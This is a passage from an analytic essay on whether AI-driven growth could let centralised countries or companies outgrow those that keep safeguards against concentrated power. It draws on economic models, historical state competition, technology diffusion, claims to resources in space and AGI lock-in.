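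Enforcement would also become harder as AI became cheaper to train. They cite an estimate that improved algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result every nine months. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $4 million in six years, even if chips didn't get cheaper. They expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control, where governments coordinate but haven't stopped the weapons from spreading. From the 1780s, England banned the export of some industrial machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers got both out, and the government gave up in the 1840s.

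That conclusion is about the whole world. A single country can restrict AI within its own borders, but it will fall behind if others refuse to join. The reasons regulation probably can't stop global growth therefore support Dai's fear about countries that act alone, at least where those countries slow deployment.

How far behind they would fall depends on how much work they reserved for people. Erdil and Besiroglu model an economy in which all tasks are needed and AI does some of them at almost no cost, so that people and other resources can move to the rest. Output then rises by a factor of up to

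f^(−1/(1 − σ))

where f is the share of tasks that AI can't or mustn't do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. A lower σ means that tasks are harder to substitute for each other, so the slow ones hold up everything else.

| Share of tasks left to people | Maximum output if σ is 0.5 | Maximum output if σ is 0.33 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 times today's | 2.8 times today's |
| 25% | 16 times today's | 8 times today's |
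| 10% | 100 times today's | 32 times today's |

In the middle column, a country that reserved a quarter of tasks for people would end up with about a sixth of the output of one that reserved a tenth. Both would be far richer than they are now. These figures are upper limits, since AI would need almost unlimited computing power to reach them. If AI added only nine times today's effort to each task, even full automation would raise output at most tenfold.

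The formula depends on what AI is allowed to do, not on who owns it. A rule that keeps human judges in court increases f. Splitting an AI company in two leaves f unchanged, though it could still reduce output if the new companies were less efficient. A country worried about growth therefore has more reason to be careful with broad limits on AI use than with limits on ownership.

### Governments and the fear of falling behind

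The European Union has already postponed some of its limits on AI use. Its AI Act would have imposed duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2026. According to National Law Review, a law that took effect on 27 July moved the start to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. One official reason was that the technical standards weren't ready, but the European Commission also presented the change as a way to make Europe more competitive. Nagar and Eaves mention a Commission survey in which companies named legal barriers, such as uncertainty over liability, among the main obstacles to adopting AI.

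In the same month, the Commission ordered Google to open parts of Android to competing AI assistants. The EU was therefore making AI easier to deploy while limiting one company's control over it.

President Trump vowed in September 2026 never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. Days earlier, he had said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". His statements and the European delay suggest that governments will loosen safeguards if they believe that safeguards slow growth, which is the pressure Dai described. They are not evidence that safeguards slow growth.

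However, local political pressure can outweigh the investment that data centres bring, because people who share a grid with them can vote. In August 2026 Texas paused grid approvals for data centres, even though it had long used tax breaks to attract them. The national effect may be small, because developers can build in other states. If computing capacity were doubling every year and every state paused for six months, the country would then have about 29% less capacity than without the pause for as long as the doubling continued. A pause like this doesn't disperse control of AI and could even concentrate it, since companies that already have data centres would face fewer new competitors.

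## Does a country with a smaller economy lose its influence?

Wei Dai worried about slow growth because he expected countries that fell behind to have less and less say in bargaining with others. Growing more slowly than its neighbours can otherwise do a country's citizens little harm, even over decades, because they still get richer every year. Dai made this argument in the comments under *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, where Rohin Shah repeatedly asked what would happen to a less efficient country.

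### The exchange between Dai and Shah

The argument Dai ended up with has five steps:

1. Domestic politics, competition for power and prestige, and war all push countries towards putting their economies under the control of AGI that answers to a few people.
2. The only thing pushing the other way is political pressure against centralisation, which exists in some countries and not in others.
3. Countries where that pressure succeeds may fall far behind in economic growth.
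4. If they do, they will control few resources and have little bargaining power, so their wishes will hardly affect the long-run future.
5. Anyone thinking about the long-run future "might as well ignore them and focus on the others".

Dai had begun with a simpler argument, that inefficient countries couldn't hold out against efficient ones. Shah agreed that military competition would put pressure on inefficient countries. Without it, he questioned whether they would disappear, since a country can waste money for a century without going bankrupt as a company would. Voters might choose a new government, but governments would then be competing to please voters, which Shah thought probably wasn't too risky.

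Dai answered that countries ultimately compete for a say in the fate of the universe. Shah replied that this could motivate only governments that had thought through the long-term effects of AI, considered this argument and trusted it enough to act. Natural selection doesn't need such foresight, because animals that are bad at finding food leave fewer offspring. Shah saw no similar feedback among countries, so he doubted that competition would make them all efficient.

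Dai then conceded that he had oversimplified. He now expected the contest over the universe to come last, when everyone would understand the stakes. Until then, he expected more ordinary motives to drive events. Authoritarian governments would centralise further because they already lean that way. Countries with weak competition laws would let companies centralise. Leaders and voters want diplomatic and military power and prestige, and some countries would fight.

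This deals with Shah's point about foresight, since a president who wants a stronger army doesn't need a theory of the far future. It doesn't show that anything would eliminate the countries where power stayed dispersed, but step 4 doesn't require that. If centralised countries grow faster, a rising share of world output comes under centralised control even if every country survives and none changes its institutions.

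Step 2 is more doubtful, because voters wouldn't be alone in having a reason to resist. A government that put the whole economy under one AGI would be taking companies from their owners, budgets from ministries and commands from generals. All of them could obstruct the plan for as long as the government still needed them.

### A gap of three percentage points

Suppose two economies start equal and one grows by 10% a year and the other by 7%. After t years the slower one's share of their joint output is

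1 / (1 + (1.10/1.07)^t)

| Years | Faster economy's size compared with the slower one's | Slower economy's share of joint output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times | 50% |
| 25 | 2 times | 33% |
| 50 | 4 times | 20% |
| 100 | 16 times | 6% |
| 200 | 252 times | 0.4% |

After 50 years the slower economy is 29 times its original size and produces a fifth of the total. China is influential with a smaller share of world output than that. A share of 0.4% is closer to Denmark's. Dai's argument therefore depends on how long the gap in growth lasts as well as on its size, and such gaps have rarely lasted long. The economists Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers found in 2014 that a country's growth in one decade is a poor guide to its growth in the next. If growth accelerated, though, the leader might need much less time to pull far ahead.

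A fifth of output may also bring more or less than a fifth of the influence. If countries get what they want by paying for it, influence should roughly follow output. If they get it by threatening war, the stronger side may do better than that. Economists often write a country's chance of winning a conflict as

p = s^k / (s^k + f^k)

where s is its own resources, f is its opponent's and k measures how decisive an advantage in resources is. With a fourfold disadvantage, the slower country's chance is 20% if k is 1, about 6% if k is 2 and 1.5% if k is 3. Nobody knows what k would be for armies of machines. It could well be higher than it is now, because a poorer country couldn't make up for having fewer machines with braver soldiers.

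A slower-growing country's influence also depends on how many rivals have outgrown it. Suppose two faster-growing rivals each have 40% of the world economy, the slower country has 20%, and any two of the three can impose a decision on the third. The slower country's support is then worth as much as either rival's, despite its smaller economy. If a single country has the whole 80% and can act alone, the slower country's support is worth nothing. So step 4 is most convincing when one centralised country has the entire lead.

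### Should anyone ignore the countries that fall behind?

Step 5 doesn't follow from step 4, even if the gap becomes large. As a forecast, step 5 leaves out the influence that countries with smaller economies still have, which is acceptable if that influence is 0.4% but a serious error if it is 20%. As advice about where to direct effort, it must also account for how much difference the effort would make.

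Even if centralised countries will have 95% of the influence over the long-run future and the rest 5%, a reformer could have more effect by working on the rest. If she has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing policy in the centralised countries, where a few people decide everything, and a 1 in 20 chance in the others, where she can publish, sue and stand for election, her expected effect is 0.095% of the total in the former and 0.25% in the latter. These probabilities are invented, but openness to persuasion is one of the main differences between the two kinds of country, so it seems wrong to leave it out of the calculation. Many millions of people would also live in the slower-growing countries, and their governments' treatment of them would matter whatever happened elsewhere.

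### Did competition remove the weaker states of Europe?

European history is the usual evidence that competition does eliminate states. The sociologist Charles Tilly counted about 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. He argued that war drove much of the change, because rulers needed larger armies to survive. They built administrations that could tax and conscript, and they absorbed neighbours who hadn't. If Tilly is right, the feedback that Shah says is missing existed in Europe for centuries.

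Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional Selection in International Relations*, thinks this leaves too much out. He asks why states with one ruler and fixed borders displaced two rivals that had been doing well, the Italian city-states and leagues of trading towns such as the Hanseatic League. Wealth can't be the whole answer, because in the middle of the fifteenth century Venice and its mainland territory had 60% more revenue than France. His explanation has several parts:

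- Kings who controlled their whole territory could standardise coins, measures and courts, which made trade cheaper and gave them more to spend on war.
- They could also keep promises on behalf of their subjects, so other rulers preferred to deal with them. The Hanseatic League couldn't. When England accused its members of piracy, it replied that it had no control over individual towns.
- Towns and princes who noticed all this switched sides or copied the kings. Some Hanseatic towns put themselves under the protection of territorial rulers, and German princes imitated the kings' administration.

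This supports Dai's argument, because copying and switching sides can spread a form of government without a war. But the successful states were centralised in the sense that they had one source of law, which is compatible with a parliament and courts that restrain the ruler. Spruyt cites research by Douglass North and Barry Weingast on why England could borrow more cheaply than France and so fight at much lower cost. They gave much of the credit to Parliament, which made it harder for the king to default.

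The process was also very slow. According to Spruyt, the city-states were losing ground long before Napoleon abolished them. *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2016), by the political scientist Scott Abramson, uses data on every European state between 1100 and 1790 and finds that small states continued to thrive well into the period when large ones had supposedly taken over. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that war selected for size. Small states lasted as a type, but individual states were less secure. The average European state with at least one city survived for less than a century, according to Works in Progress' *The entrepreneurial state*.

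### The partition of Poland–Lithuania

The best historical evidence for Dai's view is probably Poland–Lithuania, which dispersed power among its nobles more than any other large European country. A rule called the liberum veto let a single member of parliament end the session and cancel everything it had passed. The country therefore struggled to raise taxes or reform itself. Around 1770 it had fewer than 20,000 soldiers, while Prussia, with less than half as many people, had roughly 150,000. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided the whole country among themselves between 1772 and 1795.

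Poland's neighbours helped keep it weak. In 1764 Russia and Prussia secretly agreed to preserve the Polish constitution, including the right of any single member of parliament to veto legislation. Reformers abolished the veto in 1791, and Russia invaded the following year. Poland shows that a country can disperse power so widely that it can't defend itself, and that its rivals may want it to stay that way. It doesn't show that a country whose parliament used ordinary majority voting would have met the same end.

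Karaman and Pamuk (2013) found that European states under the pressure of war raised more tax revenue with representative government if their economies were urban and commercial, and with authoritarian government if their economies were rural and agricultural. Poland–Lithuania had a representative government, at least for nobles, in an agricultural economy, a combination less suited to raising tax revenue.

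It is unclear whether an AI economy would be more like a commercial economy or an agricultural one. Merchants could hide or move their wealth, so a ruler who wanted a share needed their consent, whereas he could send soldiers to collect from a farm. If most wealth took the form of software and designs that owners could move abroad, representative governments might keep the advantage they had in commercial economies. But data centres and power stations, like farms, are hard to hide or move, so a government could more easily take a share of what they produce by force.

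### How rarely states have disappeared since 1945

In *State Death in the International System*, the political scientist Tanisha Fazal (2004) estimated how a state's features affect its risk of losing its independence. She found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to lose it, because each rival feared that the other would take the buffer first. The relationship between a state's power and its survival was "tenuous", which counts against the idea that weakness alone gets a country eliminated. Poland, for example, was both weak and a buffer state.

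Fazal also found that conquest has rarely eliminated a state since 1945. *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) reports that between 1816 and 1945 a state disappeared every three years, on average, and about a quarter of all states died violently. After 1945, North Vietnam took over South Vietnam, and Iraq briefly seized Kuwait before an American-led coalition drove it out. Fazal also counts the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq as violent deaths, though the United States didn't want the territory. About half of the states that have died violently since 1816 later came back, and those whose people resisted were more likely to return.

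Shah's description has been accurate for most of the past 80 years. Dozens of poor and badly run countries have kept their independence. The question for Dai's argument is whether the causes of that independence would survive transformative AI. Fazal attributes it mainly to a norm against conquest, which the United States helped write into the United Nations Charter and then had an interest in enforcing. She adds that nuclear weapons made great powers more cautious, and that trade let countries obtain each other's resources without fighting.

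The norm against conquest is already weaker. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) describes it as crumbling and warns that other powers may be tempted to seize territory if Russia keeps parts of Ukraine. In *Might Unmakes Right* (2025), Hathaway and Shapiro blame President Trump's threats to use force over territorial claims. If the norm depends on American support, as Fazal argues in *State Death*, a change in American policy could damage it more than any new technology.

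AI could affect the other causes. Fazal notes that few occupations have achieved their long-term political aims. One reason is that local people refuse to cooperate. An occupier that wanted only land, minerals and electricity, and had machines to guard them, wouldn't need local cooperation. An economy of machines might also use much more land and energy than a service economy. Conquest could therefore become both easier and more profitable, though buying the resources would still usually be safer.

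### Nuclear weapons

A country doesn't need a large economy to deter an invasion. North Korea's output is roughly a thousandth of America's, but an invader would risk nuclear retaliation. Fazal makes a similar point about Ukraine. A coalition expelled Iraq from Kuwait, but none fought to expel Russia from Ukraine, because Russia was far stronger than Iraq and had nuclear weapons.

Deterrence can survive a very large economic gap because the richer side's defences have to be almost perfect. Suppose a country has 200 warheads, and the richer side has the same independent chance of stopping each one, either by attacking its launcher or through missile defence. If that chance is 90%, about 20 warheads get through. At 99%, only two get through on average, but there is still an 87% chance that at least one does. Even at 99.9%, that risk is 18%, which few governments would accept to conquer another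 country.

A country with 16 or 250 times the resources might get past 99.9%, though. Dai quoted the researcher Carl Shulman, who argued that a large enough economic or technological lead could let the leading power disarm everyone else. Shulman was writing about emulated human brains, and Dai thought the point might apply even more strongly to AGI. Shulman also expected that a society run by software minds willing to sacrifice themselves would accept far heavier casualties. Such an attacker would be harder to deter even if its defences were imperfect, because it could rebuild a city of machines, although its human rulers would presumably still fear being killed.

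A nuclear arsenal also addresses only part of Dai's worry. It keeps foreign armies out, but North Korea's weapons have given it hardly any say over trade rules or technical standards.

### Access to a large market

The European Union, with a little under a fifth of world output at market exchange rates, has a lot of influence over products sold outside its borders. It sets conditions for selling to its consumers, and companies often apply the same conditions everywhere because running two versions of a product is expensive. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect in 2012. In September 2023, for example, Apple began to sell iPhones worldwide with the USB-C charging port that EU law was about to require, although it had opposed the law.

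How long Europe's influence would last depends on the kind of rule. Designing a new port costs Apple about the same however many phones it sells, so if the European market keeps growing, Apple can more easily afford the change, even if other markets grow faster. But suppose a rule made a company's AI less useful and cut its profits by 10% wherever it applied the rule, and the company couldn't make a separate European version. It would accept the rule while Europe provided 20% of its profits, but it would do better to leave if Europe's share fell to 6%.

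AI might also make it cheaper to build separate versions of a product for different markets. A developer could follow European rules in Europe and ignore them elsewhere, so the EU would still protect its own residents but lose its influence over products sold outside it. Companies already hold some products back from the EU. In July 2024, Meta said it wouldn't release its next models that handle images as well as text there, because it found European regulation too unpredictable.

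Governments can also push back, as the United States did when it won an exemption from much of the global minimum tax. And access to a foreign market matters only to a country that wants to sell there. The centralised country in Dai's original post has nationalised its productive resources, and if its machines could make nearly everything it wanted, it would have little reason to accept foreign rules in order to export. It might still need imports such as minerals, which would give the countries that have them some leverage.

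### Institutions that others copy

Small countries sometimes influence others by example. The Australian colonies of Victoria and South Australia introduced the modern secret ballot in 1856, when each had a tiny economy by European standards. Britain adopted it in 1872, Massachusetts did in 1888, and most other American states followed within a few years. The reform stopped landlords and employers from checking how people voted, so it was a safeguard against concentrated power.

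This kind of influence matters most to Dai's argument, because it could disperse power inside the faster-growing countries. But governments also copy successful countries, which can favour centralisation. Spruyt describes Italian reformers who looked to Frederick the Great of Prussia and Catherine the Great of Russia when trying to overcome the divisions in their own city-states. Shulman likewise expected countries with strict rules to abandon them if a less regulated rival was pulling far ahead.

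A smaller economy can still offer most people a better life. Suppose that, after 50 years, average income is $400,000 in a centralised country and $100,000 in a dispersed one. If a tiny ruling group keeps 80% of income in the first and the richest few keep 10% in the second, everyone else averages about $80,000 in the first and $90,000 in the second. Ordinary people in the centralised country would have good reason to envy their neighbours. They would have much less reason after a century with the same gap in growth and the same division of income. If the dispersed country's average income were still $100,000, everyone else would then average about $320,000 in the centralised country and $90,000 in the dispersed one.

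Whether citizens' envy had any effect would depend on their leverage at home. In Spruyt's account, rulers had to care about defection because a town that changed sides took its trade and taxes with it. East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961 largely because it was losing skilled workers to the West. A government that ran its economy on machines would lose almost no output if dissatisfied citizens emigrated.

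## Could an economic lead become permanent?

Countries have seldom kept growing much faster than their rivals for long, and economies haven't grown faster just because they were large. AI could change that. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone. He calls the analysis speculative and treats its conclusions as tentative.

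### Growth that speeds up

In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, an economy that can turn its output into more AI workers grows at a steady rate of about 30% a year. Davidson expects growth to be superexponential, meaning that the percentage rate itself rises over time, because a larger AI workforce would also do more research, and better technology would make each new machine more productive.

He illustrates this with the same formula that described two rival AI developers earlier:

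Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the number of years and k measures how strongly output feeds back into growth. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so a larger economy grows faster. If k is 0.001, economies that start at 25 and 20 develop like this:

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio | Growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
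| 0 | 25 | 20 | 1.25 | 2.5% and 2% |
| 20 | 50 | 33 | 1.5 | 5% and 3.3% |
| 30 | 100 | 50 | 2 | 10% and 5% |
| 39 | 1,000 | 91 | 11 | 100% and 9% |

The smaller economy reaches every level of output exactly ten years after the larger one. A ten-year delay makes little difference when output grows by 2.5% a year, but a huge difference when output doubles in months. In a similar example from Davidson, a country whose economy is 50% larger than its rival's is about 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3%. If output eventually doubled every two years, a 14-year lead would equal seven doublings, so the leader's economy would be 128 times as large as its rival's.

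The formula can't hold forever, because the larger economy's output would become infinite in year 40. Before then, that economy would run short of energy or materials, or machines would be building more machines as fast as they can. Davidson thinks that at that limit, the number of factories and robots could double in weeks. But once growth slowed, the smaller economy could catch up, so the formula alone describes an enormous but temporary lead.

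Most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much, as Davidson acknowledges. Mainstream estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth range from about 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points. These estimates are generally based on AI taking over only some of the work, so they are of little use for predicting growth in an economy where machines do everything, including building more machines. However, if some essential tasks stay slow, there will be no runaway growth, and a leader will pull ahead only gradually.

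### Trade and self-sufficiency

The formula treats each country as if it grew only from its own output. Countries that trade also use each other's goods and inventions, so the size of the whole trading bloc matters. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading while everyone else continued, the starting sizes in the formula would be 25 and 75, and the US share would fall below 5% within 12 years. Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output before it can leave the others behind. Below that level it can't bargain for a larger share either, because refusing to trade would hurt it more than the others.

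He thinks the leader in AI could plausibly come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900, and a similar eightfold increase relative to everyone else would give the United States about 70%. This is a loose comparison, since Britain took 400 years and never came close to half. The result also depends on how we measure output. At purchasing power parity, the United States starts from under 15%, so the same increase would take it to only 58%, while China would reach about two-thirds.

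A bloc could reach more than half of world output sooner than a single country could. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce 50.5%, so they would lose their majority if Canada left.

Even a country with more than half of world output can't make everything it needs. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and anyone cut off from it would have to rediscover decades of engineering. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might reduce output everywhere to a third of its previous level. Recovery would take 37 years at 3% annual growth, but about 19 months if output doubled every year. A leader might therefore accept the loss, avoid it by separating its economy gradually, or use the threat of separation to win a trade deal that preserves its lead.

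This assumes that both sides lose the same share of their output. If a leader with 60% of output lost two-thirds of it and the others lost half of theirs, the two sides would end up level. The others might well lose less, because they have most of the specialised suppliers. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill expects Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan to have substantial bargaining power in the early stages of very fast AI progress, because chip factories are slow to build.

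### Can the leader stop others from copying it?

Davidson is least certain about technological diffusion, the spread of technology from its developer to other countries and companies. Followers can copy what a leader has to invent, which helps explain why Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades. AI has spread quickly so far. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in 2024, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing power on each answer. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek soon produced one by copying and improving American training methods.

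Even a government that wanted to keep its country's technology secret would find it difficult. Customers who buy access to a model can train their own models on its answers, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart. To prevent this, the government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales. Suppose the leading country produces 60 units of output and the rest of the world 40, and that selling the leading country's technology abroad would raise these figures to 66 and 54. The sales would make the leading country richer but reduce its share of world output from 60% to 55%. No single company has a reason to care about the country's share, so each will want to sell.

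Davidson expects that, by default, most of the new machines would be built outside the United States even if it led in AI, because it would have abundant machine intelligence but only a minority of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers. For example, an American company could earn a lot by having its AI direct workers in a German factory, who would use their existing equipment to make better robots. Those robots would then build the next generation in Germany. If several American companies competed for the work, the German factory might keep much of the profit, whereas a monopolist could take most of it. Competition law in the leading country would therefore also affect how widely other countries shared in the gains.

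Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, replied that copying would be too slow because spies and reverse engineers work at human speed. If AI made a century's worth of progress each year, a rival that needed six months to copy a machine would get a design 50 years out of date. Kokotajlo also expects far fewer leaks once AI replaces human researchers, because hardly anyone would know the secrets and spies could no longer get jobs as researchers.

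Davidson agreed that there would be less spying, but he suspects that published results and products on sale spread more technology than spies do. He also pointed out that AI could speed up copying as much as inventing. If the leader's output doubles every month and others follow the same path six months behind, its output is 64 times theirs, but only 1.4 times theirs if AI cuts the delay to two weeks. Followers would need good AI of their own to copy that quickly, and Kokotajlo thinks a six-month-old system would be hopelessly inferior by then. He believes that even a country as small as Israel could outgrow the rest of the world with a six-month lead, if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

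Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about how quickly the leading country could build up its industry. Davidson expects improvements in AI software to run out at some point, after which other countries would soon have equally good systems. If building robots and power stations still took years, they could catch up during that time. Kokotajlo thinks that by the time other countries had equally good AI, the leader would have built more than half of the world's useful machinery. The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody can measure how fast robots will build robots.

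Past technologies give mixed evidence on whether an economic lead would last. The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied 25 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries and found that new technologies now reach poor countries much sooner than they used to. The internet reached them only about six years after it reached rich countries. But the gap in how intensively countries use a technology once they have it has widened. A country that can't afford to build a factory gains little from copying a robot's design, so Mali might not keep up with a leader that traded freely, even though Germany probably could.

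### Who would be left behind next?

Davidson's last objection is that a majority might be afraid to set a precedent. Suppose 100 people each control 1% of the economy. If 51 of them trade only with each other, they can outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who foresees this has a reason not to join the original 51.

He doubts that this would stop them. Some members might accept the risk, as plotters do when they stage a coup. Countries might trust each other because they share an ideology, or use AI to make promises they can't break. A single country would have less to worry about, because its government could prevent part of the economy from breaking away. This assumes that the government is stronger than the people who own the machines. If it isn't, a country could outgrow the rest of the world and still leave most of its citizens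 behind.

Davidson thinks a leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it had over half of world output and made a determined, well-coordinated effort to prevent diffusion. He thinks this would most likely happen through an alliance that restricts authoritarian countries' access to AI. A small group that had seized power might also try, since it could use obedient AI systems to enforce the restrictions at home.

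A country with many competing companies will leak technology to its rivals, while an economy run by one AGI could keep its discoveries to itself. This supports Wei Dai's argument in one respect. But a centralised country that refused to trade before it had half of world output would slow its own growth more than everyone else's, so secrecy would help it keep a large lead more than it would help it gain one.

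### Could one company do it?

Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might get by being the first to automate AI research and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would then control almost all of the world's skilled mental work, since AI would do far more of it than people. But it would also need machines and buildings, and the world has about $400 trillion worth of them.

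Buying enough of them is out of the question, even at $1 trillion a year. The company would have to buy some and use them to build more. Suppose it starts with $1 trillion of capital and keeps its monopoly for another nine months. If the capital doubles every month, it grows to

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

which is more than everyone else has. Davidson estimated that capital would take about a year to double soon after AGI. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to only about $1.7 trillion in nine months. A longer monopoly would make the task easier, since with two years the capital would have to double only every 12 weeks.

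He thinks the company would probably fail, because it would need a strong monopoly, extraordinarily fast factories and a government that chose not to intervene. Governments would have obvious security reasons to intervene against a company that could convert its factories to weapons production. Specialised suppliers such as ASML might also demand a large part of the profits, or wait a few months and deal with a competitor instead.

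In a later note, Davidson called success more plausible than he had first thought. The company might use its monopoly to improve its AI far beyond human level before the nine months began, and better AI could design faster factories. A company could also keep its technology secret more easily than a country could, because one management decides what to sell. Competition law would help little, because a case can take longer than nine months just to reach trial.

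### Claiming the solar system

A leader that reaches the limits of technology stops growing, and others can then catch up. But it might use its lead to take something they can't copy. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that built solar collectors in space could have vastly more energy than all the others combined.

Suppose a lead in technology has raised a country's share of world output from 25% to 90%. If everyone stays on Earth and eventually has the same technology, the country's share of output should drift back towards its share of land, energy and materials, perhaps 25%. But if it claims 90% of the solar system's energy while ahead, it keeps about 90% of output even after everyone else has caught up technologically. Davidson considers this the main way a temporary lead could become permanent. A country whose economy was mostly in space would also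 be harder to deter with nuclear weapons, although its citizens on Earth would still be in danger.

He leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of the resources. Other countries would see what was happening and might join the race or threaten war. The outcome again depends a lot on timing. If industry in space doubled every month, a country that began six months late with the same equipment would have a sixty-fourth as much when the two ran out of unclaimed resources. If industry doubled every five years, six months would hardly matter.

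*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) extends this concern to other stars. It warns that if resources go to whoever gets there first, very few people or groups could end up controlling nearly everything people will ever be able to use. It also suggests that star systems may be easier to defend than to attack, in which case the first wave of self-replicating probes could hold what it reached permanently. The essay doesn't assume that an equal division would be better, because many people might waste their share or use it to do harm.

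International law gives limited protection against a leading country or company taking control of resources in space. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids countries from claiming territory there, but a 2015 American law supports private companies that extract resources, and Luxembourg, Japan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have similar laws. The Prindle Institute (2024) calls the result an "awkward gray zone". The 1979 Moon Agreement would have treated the Moon's resources as common property, but no major spacefaring country has ratified it. No global body has clear authority over resource extraction in space, according to Brookings Register's *Capitalism and the cosmos* (2025).

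It also points out that nobody has a viable business model for bringing space resources back to Earth. That is a good reason to expect little mining soon, but a machine economy might not need to bring much back. Solar-powered computers in orbit could do useful work and send down only the results. MacAskill thinks governments neglect the question because they consider rapid expansion into space extremely unlikely within 10 to 30 years. He suggests rules that would take effect only if the space economy reached, say, 1% of Earth's. Governments might accept such rules more readily now, while nobody knows who will be ahead.

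### Would trade undo an unequal start?

Goldstein and Salib are less worried about who gets there first. Owners can sell resources to people who have better uses for them, so the first distribution need not be final, just as Standard Oil's early lead didn't last. They prefer clear, medium-sized property rights to common ownership or equal division, even if those rights go to whoever arrives first. Common ownership weakens the incentive to put resources to use, and dividing them into billions of tiny shares would make it expensive to assemble enough for a large project.

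This is a good argument that somebody would use the resources well, but a much weaker one that trade would disperse wealth, because a seller gets something of roughly equal value in return. Suppose one country owns 90 units of resources and another owns 10, and trade between them creates 20 more units of value, which they split equally. The richer country ends up with 100 units and the poorer one with 20. Trade has doubled the poorer country's wealth, but the richer one still has 83% of the total.

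The comparison with Standard Oil is also less reassuring when applied to space. New oilfields helped Standard's competitors, but if one country had already claimed the solar system, newcomers would have no equivalent within reach. Substitutes wouldn't help much either, since every industry needs energy and matter. A democratic government can break up a monopoly at home, but no government could break up a country far stronger than all the others.

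Goldstein and Salib report that Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade could stop. Most trade now happens because people want different things, or want them at different times. But two owners might each want only as many stars as possible, value the thousandth as much as the first and not mind waiting. Neither would then give up a star for less than a star, so their initial division would be permanent.

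Goldstein and Salib reply that the owners could still gain by specialising. One might develop better engines while the other learned to turn matter into computers more efficiently. Because the universe is expanding, more of it moves out of reach every year, so faster engines would let both owners reach more stars. The reply is convincing that two owners with identical aims could gain a lot from trade. But they would trade knowledge and services, so the owner who began with most of the stars could still end up with most of them.

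### Could AGI make a regime permanent?

Lock-in is a state of affairs that stays very hard to reverse for a very long time. Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in 2021 that transformative AI could produce societies that stay stable for billions of years. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”*, he called this claim one of the weakest parts of his case because no in-depth technical report supported it.

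Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman made a much more detailed argument in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). Regimes usually change because rulers die, successors have different aims or rivals overthrow them. An institution run by AGI could avoid the first two problems. Its systems needn't age, and it could store exact copies of its goals and of the systems that interpret them. If a system began to behave differently, the others could compare it with the stored copy and restore it.

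Storing the goals accurately is the easier part. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance every year of an error in a particular digit. With only one copy, an error is more likely than not within a century. If the institution keeps 11 copies, compares them every year and corrects any that disagree with the majority, the chance that most of them are wrong is less than one in a billion a year. This assumes that errors occur independently, so a hacker who could alter every copy at once would still be a threat.

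Rivals are a harder problem, because an institution with perfect memory can still be invaded. Goldstein and Salib point out that the argument relies on a "dominant institution" with uncontested economic and military power, and that no such institution has ever existed. They therefore think the main question about lock-in is how one could emerge. One suggestion in *AGI and Lock-in* is that most of the world's powers might agree to create one and give it detailed goals. Goldstein and Salib doubt this would happen, because those powers could instead sign a treaty and revise it later.

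They are right that technical feasibility doesn't make lock-in likely. Their historical point is less persuasive, because no country has ever been able to build its own workers or claim a billion times the energy available on Earth. Davidson's analysis describes how a dominant power could emerge without anyone's agreement. Elections and separated powers wouldn't stop such a country from dominating others, even if they kept one person from controlling it. But the scenario depends on a long series of assumptions, in which growth accelerates sharply, the leader passes half of world output and blocks diffusion, and it then claims most of the resources in space before anyone stops it.

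Lock-in might also happen in part of the world, even if no single institution dominates all of it. A dictator with a nuclear arsenal and loyal AI systems could make his rule very hard to end while other countries carried on as before. Competition from abroad might eventually weaken him, or he might close his borders and accept slower growth. Two such powers might divide the solar system between them and leave each other alone.

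Goldstein and Salib add that lock-in may do less harm than people fear, because markets can satisfy people's preferences even if nobody's values improve. But the harm depends on what gets locked in. Permanent selfishness would be tolerable in a society with open markets and elections, but permanent control by a group that could abolish both would not be. Existing safeguards are meant to prevent this second kind of lock-in.

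MacAskill recommends putting expiry dates in major new laws and institutions, so that they lapse unless governments renew them. He cites Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones after five years. This arrangement made other countries more willing to join a project led by the United States. An institution that already dominated the world could ignore its expiry date, so expiry dates only work while other members are strong enough to insist on them.

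## Can countries that keep their safeguards protect themselves by acting together?

Wei Dai's warning is about countries that resist centralisation while their rivals don't. If the rivals accepted similar limits, a country could keep its safeguards without falling behind, even if the safeguards slowed its growth. It might also protect itself without their agreement, by joining an alliance large enough to set terms or by controlling something its rivals need.

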